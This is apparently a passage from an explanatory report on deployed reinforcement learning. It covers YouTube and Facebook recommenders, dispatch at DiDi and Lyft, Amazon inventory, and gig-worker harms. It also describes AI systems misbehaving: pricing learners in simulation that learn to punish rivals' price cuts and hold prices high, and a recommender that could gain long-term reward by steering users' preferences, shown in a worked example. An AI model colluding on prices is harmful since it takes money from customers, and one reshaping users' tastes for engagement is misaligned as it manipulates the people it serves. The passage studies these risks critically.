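Ie and colleagues worked on the ranking model, which is closer to what users see. Their method, SlateQ, estimates the long-term value of a *slate*, the set of videos on a page. Learning a separate value for every possible slate is hopeless, since even 20 videos make 1,140 different sets of three. SlateQ instead learns a value for each video and combines them:

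value of slate = Σ P(user picks video i from the slate) × Q(s, i)

Here Q(s, i) is the engagement expected from video i once the user clicks it, plus the engagement expected on later visits. The formula assumes that what happens next depends on the video the user picks and not on the ones left unwatched.

In an invented example, a comedy clip has an appeal of 0.6 and viewers watch it for 10 minutes, while a documentary has an appeal of 0.4 and viewers watch it for 12. A myopic ranker that multiplies appeal by watch time puts the clip first, by 6 to 4.8. SlateQ also counts the time viewers spend on later visits. If that brings the totals to 20 minutes for the clip and 45 for the documentary, SlateQ puts the documentary first, by 18 to 12.

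In the live system, the training target for a clicked video was its immediate engagement plus the model's estimate of the engagement that the next visit to the home page would bring. Later visits counted for less the more time had passed, and the calculation stopped after a set number of days. Ie and colleagues tested the system on a small share of YouTube's users for three weeks. Those users had significantly more engagement time per session than users of the existing ranker.

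The test is a clean comparison of two horizons because the new and old models had the same inputs and network structure. But the outcome was again engagement, so the test does not show whether people were happier with the documentary.

The paper's simulations give every item a quality score, so they measure quality as well as engagement. In one test, SlateQ produced more engagement than a method that learned each slate separately (171 against 164), but it recommended items of slightly lower average quality. In another, SlateQ beat a myopic recommender on both measures. Looking further ahead can therefore raise quality, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how users respond to good and bad items, and in a simulation the researchers choose that response.

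### Facebook's send-or-drop decision

Facebook used its Horizon platform to decide whether to send or drop each push notification. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2019) explain in *Horizon* that the earlier system scored each notification with a weighted sum of the predicted chances of a click and of a meaningful interaction. That score missed late or indirect effects and gave notifications full credit for visits that would have happened anyway.

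Gauci and colleagues write that the new system received rewards for interactions and activity on Facebook, and a penalty for every notification it sent. It learned two values, Q(send) and Q(drop), which estimated the total future reward after each decision. It sent a notification if Q(send) exceeded Q(drop) by a large enough margin.

An invented example shows why the gap matters. Sending a notification carries a penalty of 0.5 points. Before the penalty, a daily visitor will earn the system 10 points without the notification and 10.1 with it, while an occasional visitor will earn it 2 points without and 3.5 with. After the penalty, sending loses 0.4 points for the daily visitor and gains 1 for the occasional one. A click predictor could easily make the opposite choice, since daily visitors probably click more.

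Facebook's announcement of the platform describes the reward more favorably, as given when someone engages with a post they would otherwise have missed. Logs can't record what a person would have missed, so the system has to estimate it by comparing the results of sending and dropping a notification. The activity it rewards may or may not be worth an interruption.

Gauci and colleagues controlled the volume of notifications with both the penalty and a feedback controller, which adjusted the sending threshold to keep the mix of decisions close to that of the previous system. The controller worked more like an external limit than a term in the reward. Facebook claimed that notifications became more relevant without becoming more numerous, but the controller helped to hold the number steady. As evidence of relevance, the company reported a rise in activity and meaningful interactions, without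 giving figures.

In a live test, the learned policy at first performed as well as the old system, then outperformed it as it retrained each day on data from its own decisions. A second policy handled alerts to people who manage Facebook pages. Earlier models had increased these managers' activity but lowered the click rate on the alerts. Gauci and colleagues report that the second policy raised daily, weekly and monthly activity measures without lowering the click rate. Neither account reports a harm, but neither describes asking users whether they wanted the notifications.

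### The dispute over "a different state"

Accusations against YouTube's recommender began before anyone outside the company discussed reinforcement learning. The Markup traces them to Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who collected the site's recommendations and found many of them divisive or false. In March 2018, the writer Zeynep Tufekci called YouTube "the Great Radicalizer" in a newspaper column.

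In June 2019, the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose wrote about Caleb Cain, who had moved from liberal politics to the far right while watching YouTube. Cain gave Roose a viewing history of more than 12,000 videos. Roose had also found a recording of a talk by Minmin Chen, the Google researcher who led the paper on REINFORCE. WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube’s ‘rabbit hole’ recommendation algorithm* reports that the recording had fewer than a thousand views and that Roose asked experts to explain its technical language.

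Chen said in a talk that the system could "lead the users toward a different state" rather than recommend familiar content. The New York Times, which referred to the system as Reinforce, called it "a kind of long-term addiction machine". Ditum (2019), in *How YouTube’s algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*, thought Chen's remark sounded like something a super-villain would say.

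REINFORCE is a textbook method that works with any reward and has no built-in preference for addictive or extreme videos. *State* is also a technical term. In this system it meant the summary of a user's interests, so watching a first video about sailing moves a user to a different state. A YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company used reinforcement learning in its recommendations, but said the purpose was to correct a bias towards popular videos. Chen and colleagues' paper supports him, reporting that nominations of videos outside the most popular group nearly tripled with the ordinary correction.

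The worry remains under the technical reading, because if the state summarises a person's interests, leading the person to a different state means changing those interests, or at least the system's record of them. With a horizon of several hours, the policy could earn reward that way. Researchers have since studied that incentive, mostly in simulation. Chen's remark is evidence that the system could introduce people to new subjects, but it does not identify those subjects.

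The timing suggests that this system did not radicalise Cain. YouTube recommended the video that drew him in late in 2014, and by his account and his viewing log the change was complete by November 2016. In February 2019, Chen described the reinforcement learner as YouTube's most successful launch in two years, which suggests that it launched in 2017 or later. In 2018, YouTube began recommending left-wing videos to Cain that imitated the style of the right-wing ones, and these helped to change his mind again, so if the reinforcement learner influenced him at all, it may have been by helping to move him away from right-wing views.

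The newspaper had stronger evidence about the years before. Current and former employees said that YouTube's leaders had been obsessed with engagement and had rarely considered whether the recommender spread extreme material. Far-right creators already made long videos, which did well once the recommender gave more weight to watch time. YouTube officials replied that, in the company's own tests, people who watched one extreme video then got more moderate recommendations on average, but they declined to share the data.

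In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, Munger objects to focusing on the recommender at all. He asks how different the algorithm would have had to be for Cain never to see a popular YouTuber. He argues that from about 2013 to 2017, English-language YouTube had a lot of far-right video in an internet-native style and almost nothing comparable from the left, so any system that matched young men like Cain with political videos to their taste would have led them to the same creators. He also points out that critics who call the algorithm all-powerful agree with YouTube's own chief executive.

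Munger's argument is persuasive about Cain's first exposure but weaker about what followed. Cain watched nearly 4,000 videos in 2016, more than twice as many as the year before. But he had also started a warehouse job where he could listen all day, so the increase may have had little to do with recommendations. Munger accepts that the algorithm accelerates some trends, but one person's viewing history isn't enough to measure by how much.

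### What audits of YouTube found

Researchers outside the company tried to measure this with larger samples. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues released the best-known early audit in 2019. They collected about 330,000 videos from 349 channels and more than 72 million comments, and sorted the channels into mainstream media and three political communities, from mild to extreme. They then followed the same commenters over several years and concluded that "users consistently migrate from milder to more extreme content," as quoted in a thesis by Tomkins.

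Comments show where people went but not what led them there, so Ribeiro's team also followed recommendations without logging in. They could easily get from the mildest of the three communities to the middle one, but they reached videos from the most extreme channels only through YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations.

In December 2019, Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev published an analysis of nearly 800 political channels and concluded that recommendations favoured mainstream sources over radical ones. As in the earlier audit, they collected recommendations without logging in. Critics objected that a study without personal viewing histories cannot measure what YouTube recommends to people who already watch radical videos. The objection applies equally to the earlier audit's recommendation data. By the time Columbia Journalism Review published *The YouTube ‘radicalization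 engine’ debate continues* (2020), people were citing the same kind of evidence for opposite conclusions.

Later studies tracked real people. In one, Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 consenting Americans in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on measures of racial and gender resentment. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, and the recommender rarely suggested the channels to people who didn't subscribe. Reason (2022) contrasted the study with earlier headlines, including one with the phrase "far-right radicalization factory" for the recommender.

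Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes an experiment that separates the recommender's effect from the viewer's choices. In the autumn of 2020, 527 YouTube users began from an assigned video and clicked through recommendations 20 times according to a fixed rule, such as always taking the third one. Their own accounts shaped what the site offered, but they could not choose which recommendations to follow. Recommendations became slightly narrower politically and moved slightly to the right on average. The great majority of users did not end up among extreme videos.

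Automated accounts allow much larger samples. In 2023, Muhammad Haroon and colleagues reported an audit with 100,000 of them, each trained on videos with a particular political slant. Recommendations tended to match that slant, and for right-leaning accounts the match grew stronger as the accounts followed successive recommendations. The videos did not become meaningfully more extreme. Channels that the researchers classed as problematic never supplied more than 2.5% of recommendations, but about 36% of the accounts received at least one recommendation from such a channel.

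Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues, including Ribeiro, gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people. Some accounts then watched what the person had watched next, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. The accounts that followed recommendations saw less partisan material on average, and the difference was largest for the heaviest partisan viewers. Ribeiro said that randomly following the algorithm would probably reduce the radical content people see (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*).

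Ribeiro's two studies are compatible. Commenters may have moved towards extreme channels over several years because of their own searches, subscriptions and friends, while the recommender on average offered them something milder. However, the comparison with real viewing is weakened by starting from each person's current history, because it treats choices in the experiment as the person's own when years of earlier recommendations may have shaped them.

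In 2025, a team led by Naijia Liu tested how recommendations affect opinion. Nearly 9,000 people used a site that resembled YouTube, and the researchers made its recommendations more balanced or more slanted. Slanted recommendations had little effect on people's views about policy. Each person took part only briefly, so the experiments don't rule out a slow change over years.

Several of the disagreements arise because researchers counted different things. Haroon's team, for example, found that few recommendations were problematic but that many accounts received at least one. The personalised audits all took place after January 2019, when YouTube changed its recommender to reduce the spread of what it called borderline videos. They are good evidence that the later system did not lead most people to extreme material, but they do not show what the earlier system recommended to someone like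 Cain in 2015.

### Facebook's hand-weighted feed

In January 2018, Facebook changed the ranking of its main feed to favour "meaningful social interactions". It wanted to show more posts that started conversations between friends and family, and fewer that people watched or read passively. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

This system scored posts with a weighted sum of predicted events, not with reinforcement learning. Models predicted how likely a post was to produce each kind of response, and staff decided how much each response was worth. The notification score that Horizon replaced had the same form.

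Facebook's weights for interactions with posts became public in September 2021, when The Wall Street Journal published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face 5, a share without added text 5, and a substantial comment 30. Further multipliers depended on how close the two people interacting were.

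Suppose one post is likely to get 100 likes and 2 substantial comments, and another 20 likes and 10 such comments. At 1 point per like and 30 per substantial comment, the first scores 160 and the second 320. Only the formula's multipliers for closeness distinguish ten people congratulating a friend from ten strangers arguing. Facebook's researchers described the same problem, writing that the change had unhealthy side effects on news and politics, and that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among shared posts.

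Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that its ranking rewarded divisive posts. Staff of one Polish political party, quoted in an internal Facebook report, estimated that the change in ranking had shifted their posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. This was exogenous feedback, since the people who made the posts adapted to the score.

These are self-reports from people with reasons to blame Facebook, and the party may have had other motives for negative campaigning. A later change to the weights provides better evidence. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook's data scientists had found that misinformation and low-quality news were disproportionately common among posts that drew angry reactions. The company reduced the weight of an angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. According to the documents, users then saw less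 misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not fall.

Facebook rejected the wider accusation, saying that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed and that a ranking change was not their source. One of its engineering executives said that people will find ways to exploit any optimised system, and that Facebook had a team to find and fix such problems. Zuckerberg said it was illogical to claim that Facebook promoted anger for profit, because advertisers do not want their products next to angry posts.

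The reply about decades of division addresses a claim about society as a whole, and the documents prove little about that claim. Brookings says only that the documents suggested the ranking amplified angry and polarising content and may have helped foment the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Facebook's own data scientists made the narrower claim that the weights favoured material the company itself considered harmful.

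### Whether the method or the metric did the harm

Reinforcement learning may be to blame for some of this, since a longer horizon can reward a policy for steering people's tastes. YouTube's learner also nominated more videos from outside the popular group. The New York Times argued that this favoured far-right creators, who specialised in drawing in viewers from films and games. It might equally have favoured creators who covered unrelated subjects, and Chen and colleagues do not break down the additional videos by subject.

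The case against the metric is better documented than the case against reinforcement learning. Creators gamed YouTube's view counts before 2012, when the recommender was predicting clicks. Cain moved to the right before the likely launch of the reinforcement learner. Facebook's feed rewarded anger through a formula that staff wrote by hand, and the company reduced the harm by changing a weight in the formula, without changing the learning method.

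The live effects were also small, which is evidence against a large role for the method. YouTube's watch time had grown by 50% a year for three years, according to a 2017 report cited by the newspaper. The top-K correction added 0.85%, or about eight days of growth at that rate. But the effect on a few people could be large even if the average is small, and even a fraction of a per cent is a great deal of viewing on a site with two billion monthly users.

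Evidence that the engagement metric was flawed doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of harm. A better optimiser maximises a flawed metric more effectively, so the two could have caused harm together. The outside audits can't separate their effects, because researchers saw only the final recommendations and did not know which component had nominated or ranked each video.

In Ie and colleagues' three-week test on YouTube, two groups of users had rankers with the same inputs and network structure. Both rankers were rewarded for engagement, but one counted it further into the future. YouTube was already identifying borderline videos in 2019, so it could have compared how many each group watched. That would have shown whether the longer horizon led people to watch more of them, at least within three weeks, but the paper reports only engagement.

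## Ride-hailing, stock control and pricing, 2018–2026

Ride-hailing companies and retailers can base a learner's reward on fares or sales instead of clicks. These measures are closer to what a company wants than watch time is, and the company already records them. But a fare affects both the passenger who pays it and the driver who earns it, and the reward may account for only one of them.

### How DiDi scores a match

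A taxi service that always sends the nearest free driver ignores where the trip will leave the car, even though that affects how well the service can answer later requests. In 2018, researchers at DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, began publishing work on dispatchers that learn to account for this. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version that DiDi used in several cities outside China.

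The learned part is a table that holds a value V for each small area of a city, an estimate of the fares a driver there can expect to collect later. After each proposed match, the system updates the value of the driver's current area:

V(here) ← V(here) + α[p(r + γV(there)) + (1 − p)γV(here) − V(here)]

Here r is the fare, p is the estimated chance that the trip is completed, γ is the discount factor and α controls how fast the table changes. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues replaced the raw fare with a rolling average of fares in the area, so that a temporary coupon would not distort what the system learned about that area.

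The matching part is conventional. Every two seconds, the system scores each possible pair of driver and order. It then uses the Hungarian algorithm, a method from 1955, to find the set of pairs with the highest total. In simplified form, the score is

p × (fare + value of destination − value of the driver's current place)

In an invented example, Anna is a driver in the city centre, where a free driver's value is 30, and Bruno is a driver in a suburb, where it is 20. One passenger wants to go to the station (fare 15, destination value 35) and the other to the outskirts (fare 20, destination value 15).

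| Pair | Chance of completion | Score from fare alone | Score with place values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, station | 90% | 13.5 | 18 |
| Bruno, outskirts | 70% | 14 | 10.5 |
| *Total* | | *27.5* | *28.5* |
| Anna, outskirts | 60% | 12 | 3 |
| Bruno, station | 90% | 13.5 | 27 |
| *Total* | | *25.5* | *30* |

A dispatcher that uses only fares sends Anna to the station and Bruno to the outskirts, because Bruno is more likely to complete the risky outskirts trip. With place values, it swaps the two drivers. If the outskirts passenger then cancels, Anna is left without a trip, but she is already in a good place to find another.

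If both trips were certain, the two pairings would tie at 35, because both serve the same orders and leave cars in the same two places. So in this simplified version, the learned values matter only when a trip might fail or there aren't enough drivers for every order. If Anna were the only free driver and both trips were certain, fares alone would favour the outskirts by 20 to 15, while place values would favour the station by 20 to 5.

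DiDi's full score puts the fare, the change in place value and a penalty such as pickup distance on a common scale, then weights them. The team used a simulator to search for weights that did well on a target such as total driver income. In one city, the search gave the fare a weight of 0.43 at the start of the day and 0.008 at the end, presumably because the table of values becomes more reliable as trips accumulate. In another city, where passengers cancelled more often, it gave the pickup penalty a much larger weight.

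### What the five-city average hides

DiDi tested a limited version for two weeks in five cities, switching every three hours between the learner and a dispatcher that did not look ahead.

| City | Calls | Total driver income | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (large) | 4.46 million | +1.977% | +0.260% |
| II (large) | 6.08 million | +1.255% | +0.680% |
| IV (medium) | 1.04 million | +0.279% | +0.453% |
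| V (small) | 0.47 million | −0.739% | −0.822% |
| VI (small) | 0.19 million | +0.145% | −1.102% |
| Average weighted by calls | | +1.342% | +0.422% |

The gain of 1.342% is within the usual range for a new dispatch policy, which Wang, Wen and colleagues (2025) put at 0.5% to 2% in *A Two-Armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing*. But the two large cities supplied 86% of the calls. If each city counted equally, the average gain in income would be only 0.58%.

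Both small cities completed a smaller share of requests under the learner. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that cars and passengers are so sparse there that sending the nearest driver already works well. The declines could also be noise, because they report no margins of error for individual cities. In City VI, income rose slightly while completions fell, which would happen if the learner favoured fewer, more expensive trips.

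The average also combines all drivers. Total driver income is proportional to the value of completed trips, so it's closer to sales than to take-home pay. It can rise while some drivers earn less, or while everyone spends more on fuel. The paper doesn't report how the gain was distributed among drivers.

Switching between dispatchers also makes them harder to compare. Wang and colleagues explain that a dispatcher changes where cars end up, so its effects continue into the next time slot, when the other dispatcher is running. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues argue that this usually makes a test understate long-term gains. They also compared one city, where DiDi used the learner full time from December 2021, with 36 others nearby and estimated an improvement of about 5.3%. This estimate is weaker evidence because it covers a single city over a short period and is based on an undisclosed mixture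 of metrics.

### Lyft's reward and the result it left out

In 2021, Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, launched a similar matcher everywhere it operated. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward equal to the driver's dollar earnings from a trip, or zero while the driver waits. The value of a place and time is what an average driver there will earn over the following hours. If two drivers start in Oakland at 7 am and earn $300 and $150 before logging off, the value is $225.

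The system updates these estimates continuously, which was useful because the project began in early 2020, when the pandemic made old data unreliable. Azagirre and colleagues used a simple weighted sum of factors such as location and time rather than a deep neural network, which they considered too opaque for such a critical system. An early version did not account for some complexities of the marketplace and recommended a significant number of poor matches, but the paper gives no further details.

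Lyft tested the matcher by switching it on and off in every region. After a switch, most measures took two to three hours to settle, so each period had to last more than four hours. The share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, riders cancelled 3% less often, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the extra revenue at over $30 million a year.

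Azagirre and colleagues don't report results for driver earnings, the quantity the system was trained to maximise, although they write that drivers also benefited through higher earnings opportunities. More completed rides mean more fares in total, but whether an individual driver earned more per hour depends on how many other drivers the extra work attracted and how much of each fare Lyft kept.

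### Amazon's stock and the suppliers its simulator left out

A retailer that orders too little stock loses sales, and one that orders too much ties up money in its warehouses. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, most of them at Amazon, trained a policy to decide how much of each product to order. Its reward is the cash that comes in minus the cash that goes out:

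reward = price × units sold − unit cost × units ordered

Sales records understate demand, because nobody can buy a product that has run out. Madeka and colleagues corrected for this with page views. If 30 of the 600 people who view a product while it is in stock buy it, and another 400 view it after it sells out, the estimated demand is 50 units. They then simulated by replaying the corrected history, assuming that the retailer's orders don't affect demand, prices or delivery times.

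In a live test, Madeka and colleagues randomly assigned 10,000 products to the learned policy or the existing system for 26 weeks. The learned policy held about 12% less stock (give or take 6 points), with no detectable change in revenue. In the simulator, however, suppliers always deliver everything the retailer orders. Madeka and colleagues warned that where suppliers fall short, a policy that buys more might do better.

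In *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023), Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues extended the simulator to orders that arrive in several shipments or only in part. They also reported the first trial again, this time with 15.2% less stock, 31.1% more units ordered and no significant change in the reward. A policy designed for full deliveries might well produce this pattern, because partial deliveries would leave stock short and the policy would order again.

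The policy trained in the new simulator did better in two further live trials, raising the reward by 3.5% and 2.7%. It held 11.1% and 3.3% more stock than the existing system, whereas the first policy had held less. The reward had the same form throughout, so the different behaviour probably came from the more realistic model of suppliers.

The reward has no separate term for storage, so it penalizes buying stock early only because the retailer discounts later sales. A retailer with full warehouses would need to add a cost or a limit, much as engineers did for cooling plants.

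Alibaba, the Chinese retailer, also uses reinforcement learning to control stock. *DeepStock* (2026) reports that in April 2025 its policy cut the time international products spent in stock by an average of one day, with no distinguishable change in how often they ran out. Both results come from comparing the policy with a calculation of what the old algorithm would have done, which is weaker evidence than Amazon's randomised test.

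### Why DiDi replaced a handcrafted reward in Brazil

A better driver may become free ten seconds after an order arrives, so DiDi briefly delays some matches between drivers and orders. Delaying the right matches reduces cancellations, but passengers wait for no benefit if DiDi picks the wrong ones.

*ALIGN-HOLD* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of this system. The earlier one, EXHOLD, was a contextual bandit that sorted each pair into a tier, which a separate step converted into a delay. Engineers wrote its reward by hand, combining completed trips, passenger and driver cancellations, waiting, and driver effort.

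Zhang and colleagues report that the right weights differ between regions and times of day, because people care differently about waiting, destinations and fares. Engineers therefore had to recalibrate a single formula for every market frequently by hand, and it could still be wrong for a particular city at night. They don't give the old weights or say how often engineers changed them.

The new version learns its reward from comparisons between related events in DiDi's logs. In each comparison, one event led to a completed trip and the other did not. There are three kinds of pairs:

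- the same order, offered without success and then completed within ten minutes
- the same driver, with one completed and one failed match within an hour
- different drivers and orders in the same area at nearly the same time

A reward model gives each event a score. Training adjusts the scores so that completed trips rank higher, using the formula

chance that A ranks above B = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

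If the model scores a completed trip 1.2 and a failed one 0.2, it assigns a 73% probability to the completed trip being the better one, which is correct. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 27% and the penalty 1.31, so training would change the model more.

Companies use the same method to train chatbots from people's choices between answers, but here nobody is asked to choose. Zhang and colleagues had to allow for failures that reveal little about the match, such as when a driver misses a notification or a passenger's plans change. They used difficult pairs for a fifth of each training batch but left out the most difficult tenth, which were more likely to be mislabelled. The model also gave nearly the same score to many events with different outcomes, so they ignored those events when training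 the policy.

The policy is still a contextual bandit. It chooses between immediate release and three levels of delay, and learns in a simulator where the fixed reward model scores each decision.

### The 28-day test

DiDi compared the two versions in five Brazilian cities from 31 May to 27 June 2026, alternating between them in half-hour slots. The test covered about 100,000 requests a day.

| Measure | Change from the old version | Statistically significant |
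|---|---|---|
| Trips completed | +0.57% | Yes |
| Driver income | +0.64% | Yes |
| Passenger cancels before a driver accepts | −1.85% | Yes |
| Passenger cancels after a driver accepts | −2.07% | Yes |
| Driver cancels after accepting | −1.35% | No |
| Time until a driver accepts | −0.20% | No |
| Share of pairs held back | +0.04% | Not tested |

These are relative changes, so if 70% of requests normally ended in a trip, a gain of 0.57% would mean about 400 more trips a day across the five cities. Completions and driver income rose in every city, with larger gains at peak hours. The share of pairs held back hardly changed, so the improvement must have come mostly from holding different pairs. The new policy held more pairs with long pickups and fewer with short ones. DiDi has since adopted the policy throughout its Brazilian market.

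Half an hour is a short slot for such a test. At Lyft, most measures took two to three hours to settle after the matcher changed. Delaying a match by seconds probably disturbs a city less than changing the whole matching rule, but each half hour still began with the cars where the other version had left them, which could bias the results in either direction.

### What the learned reward still assumes

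Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid hand-set trade-offs, but they chose by hand the rule that a completed trip beats every other outcome. The model never compares two completed trips, so a trip counts as a success whether the passenger waits three minutes or fifteen, and even if the driver crosses the city for a poor fare. The model can learn that long pickups are bad only from their higher cancellation rate. A passenger with no other way home won't cancel, so the logs will record a bad experience as a preferred one.

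The model also does not distinguish between kinds of failure. A driver who ignores an offer and a passenger who cancels after a long wait both count only as the worse outcome in a pair. Zhang and colleagues chose not to rank failures because doing so would have brought back the manual trade-offs.

The comparisons within one order may also be flawed because the completed match always comes after the failed one, so anything that increases with time could look like a sign of a good match. If the model's inputs include the passenger's waiting time, it could learn to score long waits favourably. The other two kinds of pairs should reduce this effect, and the fall in cancellations suggests that it was not severe.

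On logs kept out of training, the model's ranking agreed with the completion rule for 84.5% of pairs. This measures how well the model predicts completed trips, and nobody asked passengers or drivers whether they were satisfied.

Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with one part removed. Without the difficult training pairs, completions rose by 0.10% but driver income fell by 0.26%. When the policy also learned from the ambiguous events, completions rose by 0.17% but income fell by 0.37%. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether these small differences were statistically significant. Still, income isn't part of the reward, so nothing in training would prevent this kind of loss. DiDi caught it because it measured income separately.

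The step that turns tiers into seconds still uses EXHOLD's handcrafted values for each outcome, along with a limit on how many successful trips it may delay. Engineers no longer have to recalibrate the reward that trains the policy, but they still have to set these values.

### Reported harms to drivers and couriers

DiDi and Lyft reported totals and averages, which cannot show whether particular workers were worse off. The best-known complaints come from journalists, courts and outside researchers. None of the following cases is confirmed to involve reinforcement learning.

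In September 2020, the Chinese magazine *Renwu* described couriers for the delivery companies Meituan and Ele.me who ran red lights to meet shrinking time limits. It reported that the average delivery in China took ten minutes less in 2019 than in 2016. It also described a feedback loop in which couriers rushed to avoid penalties and the companies' systems used their faster delivery times to set even shorter limits. A regularly retrained model that predicts delivery times can create this loop without any reinforcement learning, and it may accurately predict how long deliveries take when couriers take risks.

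Ele.me responded by letting customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, which critics said passed the responsibility to customers. Meituan promised couriers eight minutes of flexibility. In 2021, it explained that it calculated one predicted time and three protective minimums for each order, and gave the courier the longest of the four. The minimums limit how much a short prediction can reduce the courier's time, but fast deliveries can still shorten the minimums if these are calculated from the same delivery records.

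In Italy, Deliveroo ranked couriers by reliability and by participation in busy periods, and let those with higher rankings book shifts first. In December 2020, a court in Bologna found this discriminatory because the ranking treated couriers who missed a shift through illness or a strike the same as those who missed one without such a reason. Deliveroo said it had already stopped using the system. The ranking was calculated from attendance statistics, and nothing in the case required a learning algorithm. The ranking still had a common reward design fault, because attendance was a poor proxy for reliability.

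The most detailed evidence on pay is an audit of Uber by Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford, published in 2025. They analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers, before and after Uber introduced a new form of dynamic pricing in 2023. Drivers' hourly pay fell, Uber's share of fares rose, and pay became less predictable and more unequal between drivers. Uber said it did not recognise the figures and that all its drivers were guaranteed at least the national living wage.

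The 258 drivers volunteered their data, so they may not be typical, and a comparison over time can't fully separate the effect of the pricing change from that of other changes in the market. Binns and colleagues also could not see how Uber set pay, so if a learning system was involved, its reward is unknown.

### Pricing learners that keep prices high

In the cases so far, the reward left out something its designers might have wanted to include. But a seller whose pricing algorithm maximises profit may have exactly the reward it wants, even though that reward leaves out customers' interests.

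Two hypothetical sellers can each set a high or low price. If both choose high, each earns 15 a day, and if both choose low, each earns 10. If only one chooses low, it takes most customers and earns 18, while the other earns 5. An algorithm that counts only today's profit will always choose low, because low earns more whatever the rival does.

Suppose instead that both algorithms remember yesterday's prices and respond to a price cut with one day of low prices. A seller that undercuts its rival gains 3 today and loses 5 tomorrow. At a discount factor of 0.95, tomorrow's loss counts as 4.75, so undercutting doesn't pay. High prices can last without the sellers communicating, provided both algorithms somehow learn to punish price cuts.

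Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple algorithms can learn this in simulation. Each seller used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the long-run profit expected from every price in every situation. Sellers chose from 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices in the previous period. The algorithms began with no knowledge of the market or each other, and each one's reward was its own seller's profit.

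Calvano and colleagues measured the sellers' profits on a scale where 0% is the profit under ordinary competition and 100% is what a monopoly would earn. In their main experiment, two sellers reached about 85%. The figure fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. To check how the sellers sustained high prices, the researchers forced one to cut its price after training. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This response is evidence that the algorithms had not merely failed to learn how to compete, because in that case they would have had no reason to punish a rival.

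The main objection is that the algorithms learn slowly. They needed about 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is eight years if prices change every five minutes. A company could train its algorithm in a simulator first, but its real rivals might behave differently from the simulated ones. In the main experiments, both sellers also used the same algorithm with the same settings. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning in general is sensitive to settings and can produce a poor policy without any sign of a problem.

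Two pricing algorithms with the same reward can also charge customers very different prices because they learn differently. John Asker and colleagues found that prices were much closer to competitive levels when the algorithm also worked out what the prices it had not charged would have earned, and updated its estimates for them. This suggests that some high prices in simulations come from slow or incomplete learning.

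Field studies have found higher prices but have not established the cause. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could not see which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. They reported in a 2020 working paper that profit margins rose by 9% after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software and not at all if only one did.

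One would expect that pattern if the software weakened competition. Margins took about a year to rise, which fits algorithms that learn slowly. But the researchers did not know what the software optimised or whether it used reinforcement learning. The estimates could also be off if some stations were wrongly classed as adopters, or adopted the software for reasons connected with their margins. The study used decisions at the brands' headquarters to reduce the second problem.

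Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay argue that pricing algorithms can raise prices without any learning. They studied online sellers of allergy medicines and found that some changed prices several times a day and others once a week. A fast seller can follow a simple rule to undercut any price its slower rival sets. The slower seller knows a price cut will win it few customers, so it has less reason to make one. Both can end up charging more than they would if they set prices at the same time.

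## Whether a recommender can learn to change its users, research from 2019

A recommender might earn more reward by changing what its users like, much as a pricing algorithm can by changing how its rival behaves. In 2019, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a recommender trained for long-term engagement could learn to make people's preferences more predictable instead of serving the preferences they already have. If so, the dispute over YouTube's "different state" was not only about terminology.

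The hypothesis can be stated exactly. Let V be the discounted reward a recommender can expect from the next step onwards, given the user's preferences at that point. Changing those preferences pays if

γ × [V(changed preferences) − V(unchanged preferences)] > reward given up now

At γ = 0 the left side is zero, so the change is never worthwhile. With a long horizon, even a small improvement in V can outweigh the lost reward. The system doesn't need a variable labelled "preferences", because a state that records recent clicks contains a lot of information about them. But its recommendations have to change people's tastes, and it needs enough data to learn which ones do.

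### A two-step example

In a hypothetical example, a recommender shows a user two videos in turn and earns one point per click. The user clicks on music videos 60% of the time and on dramas 40%. Showing one drama, whether or not the user clicks on it, raises the chance of a click on the next drama to 90%. The chance of a click on a music video stays at 60%.

| Videos shown | Expected clicks on the first | Expected clicks on the second | Total |
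|---|---|---|---|
| Music, music | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Music, drama | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Drama, music | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Drama, drama | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A short-horizon learner with γ = 0 shows music first, because music gets 0.6 expected clicks and drama gets 0.4. The user's taste doesn't change, so the learner shows music again. A long-horizon learner that counts both videos equally shows two dramas, losing 0.2 expected clicks on the first video to gain 0.3 on the second. Showing two dramas becomes the better choice when γ is above two thirds.

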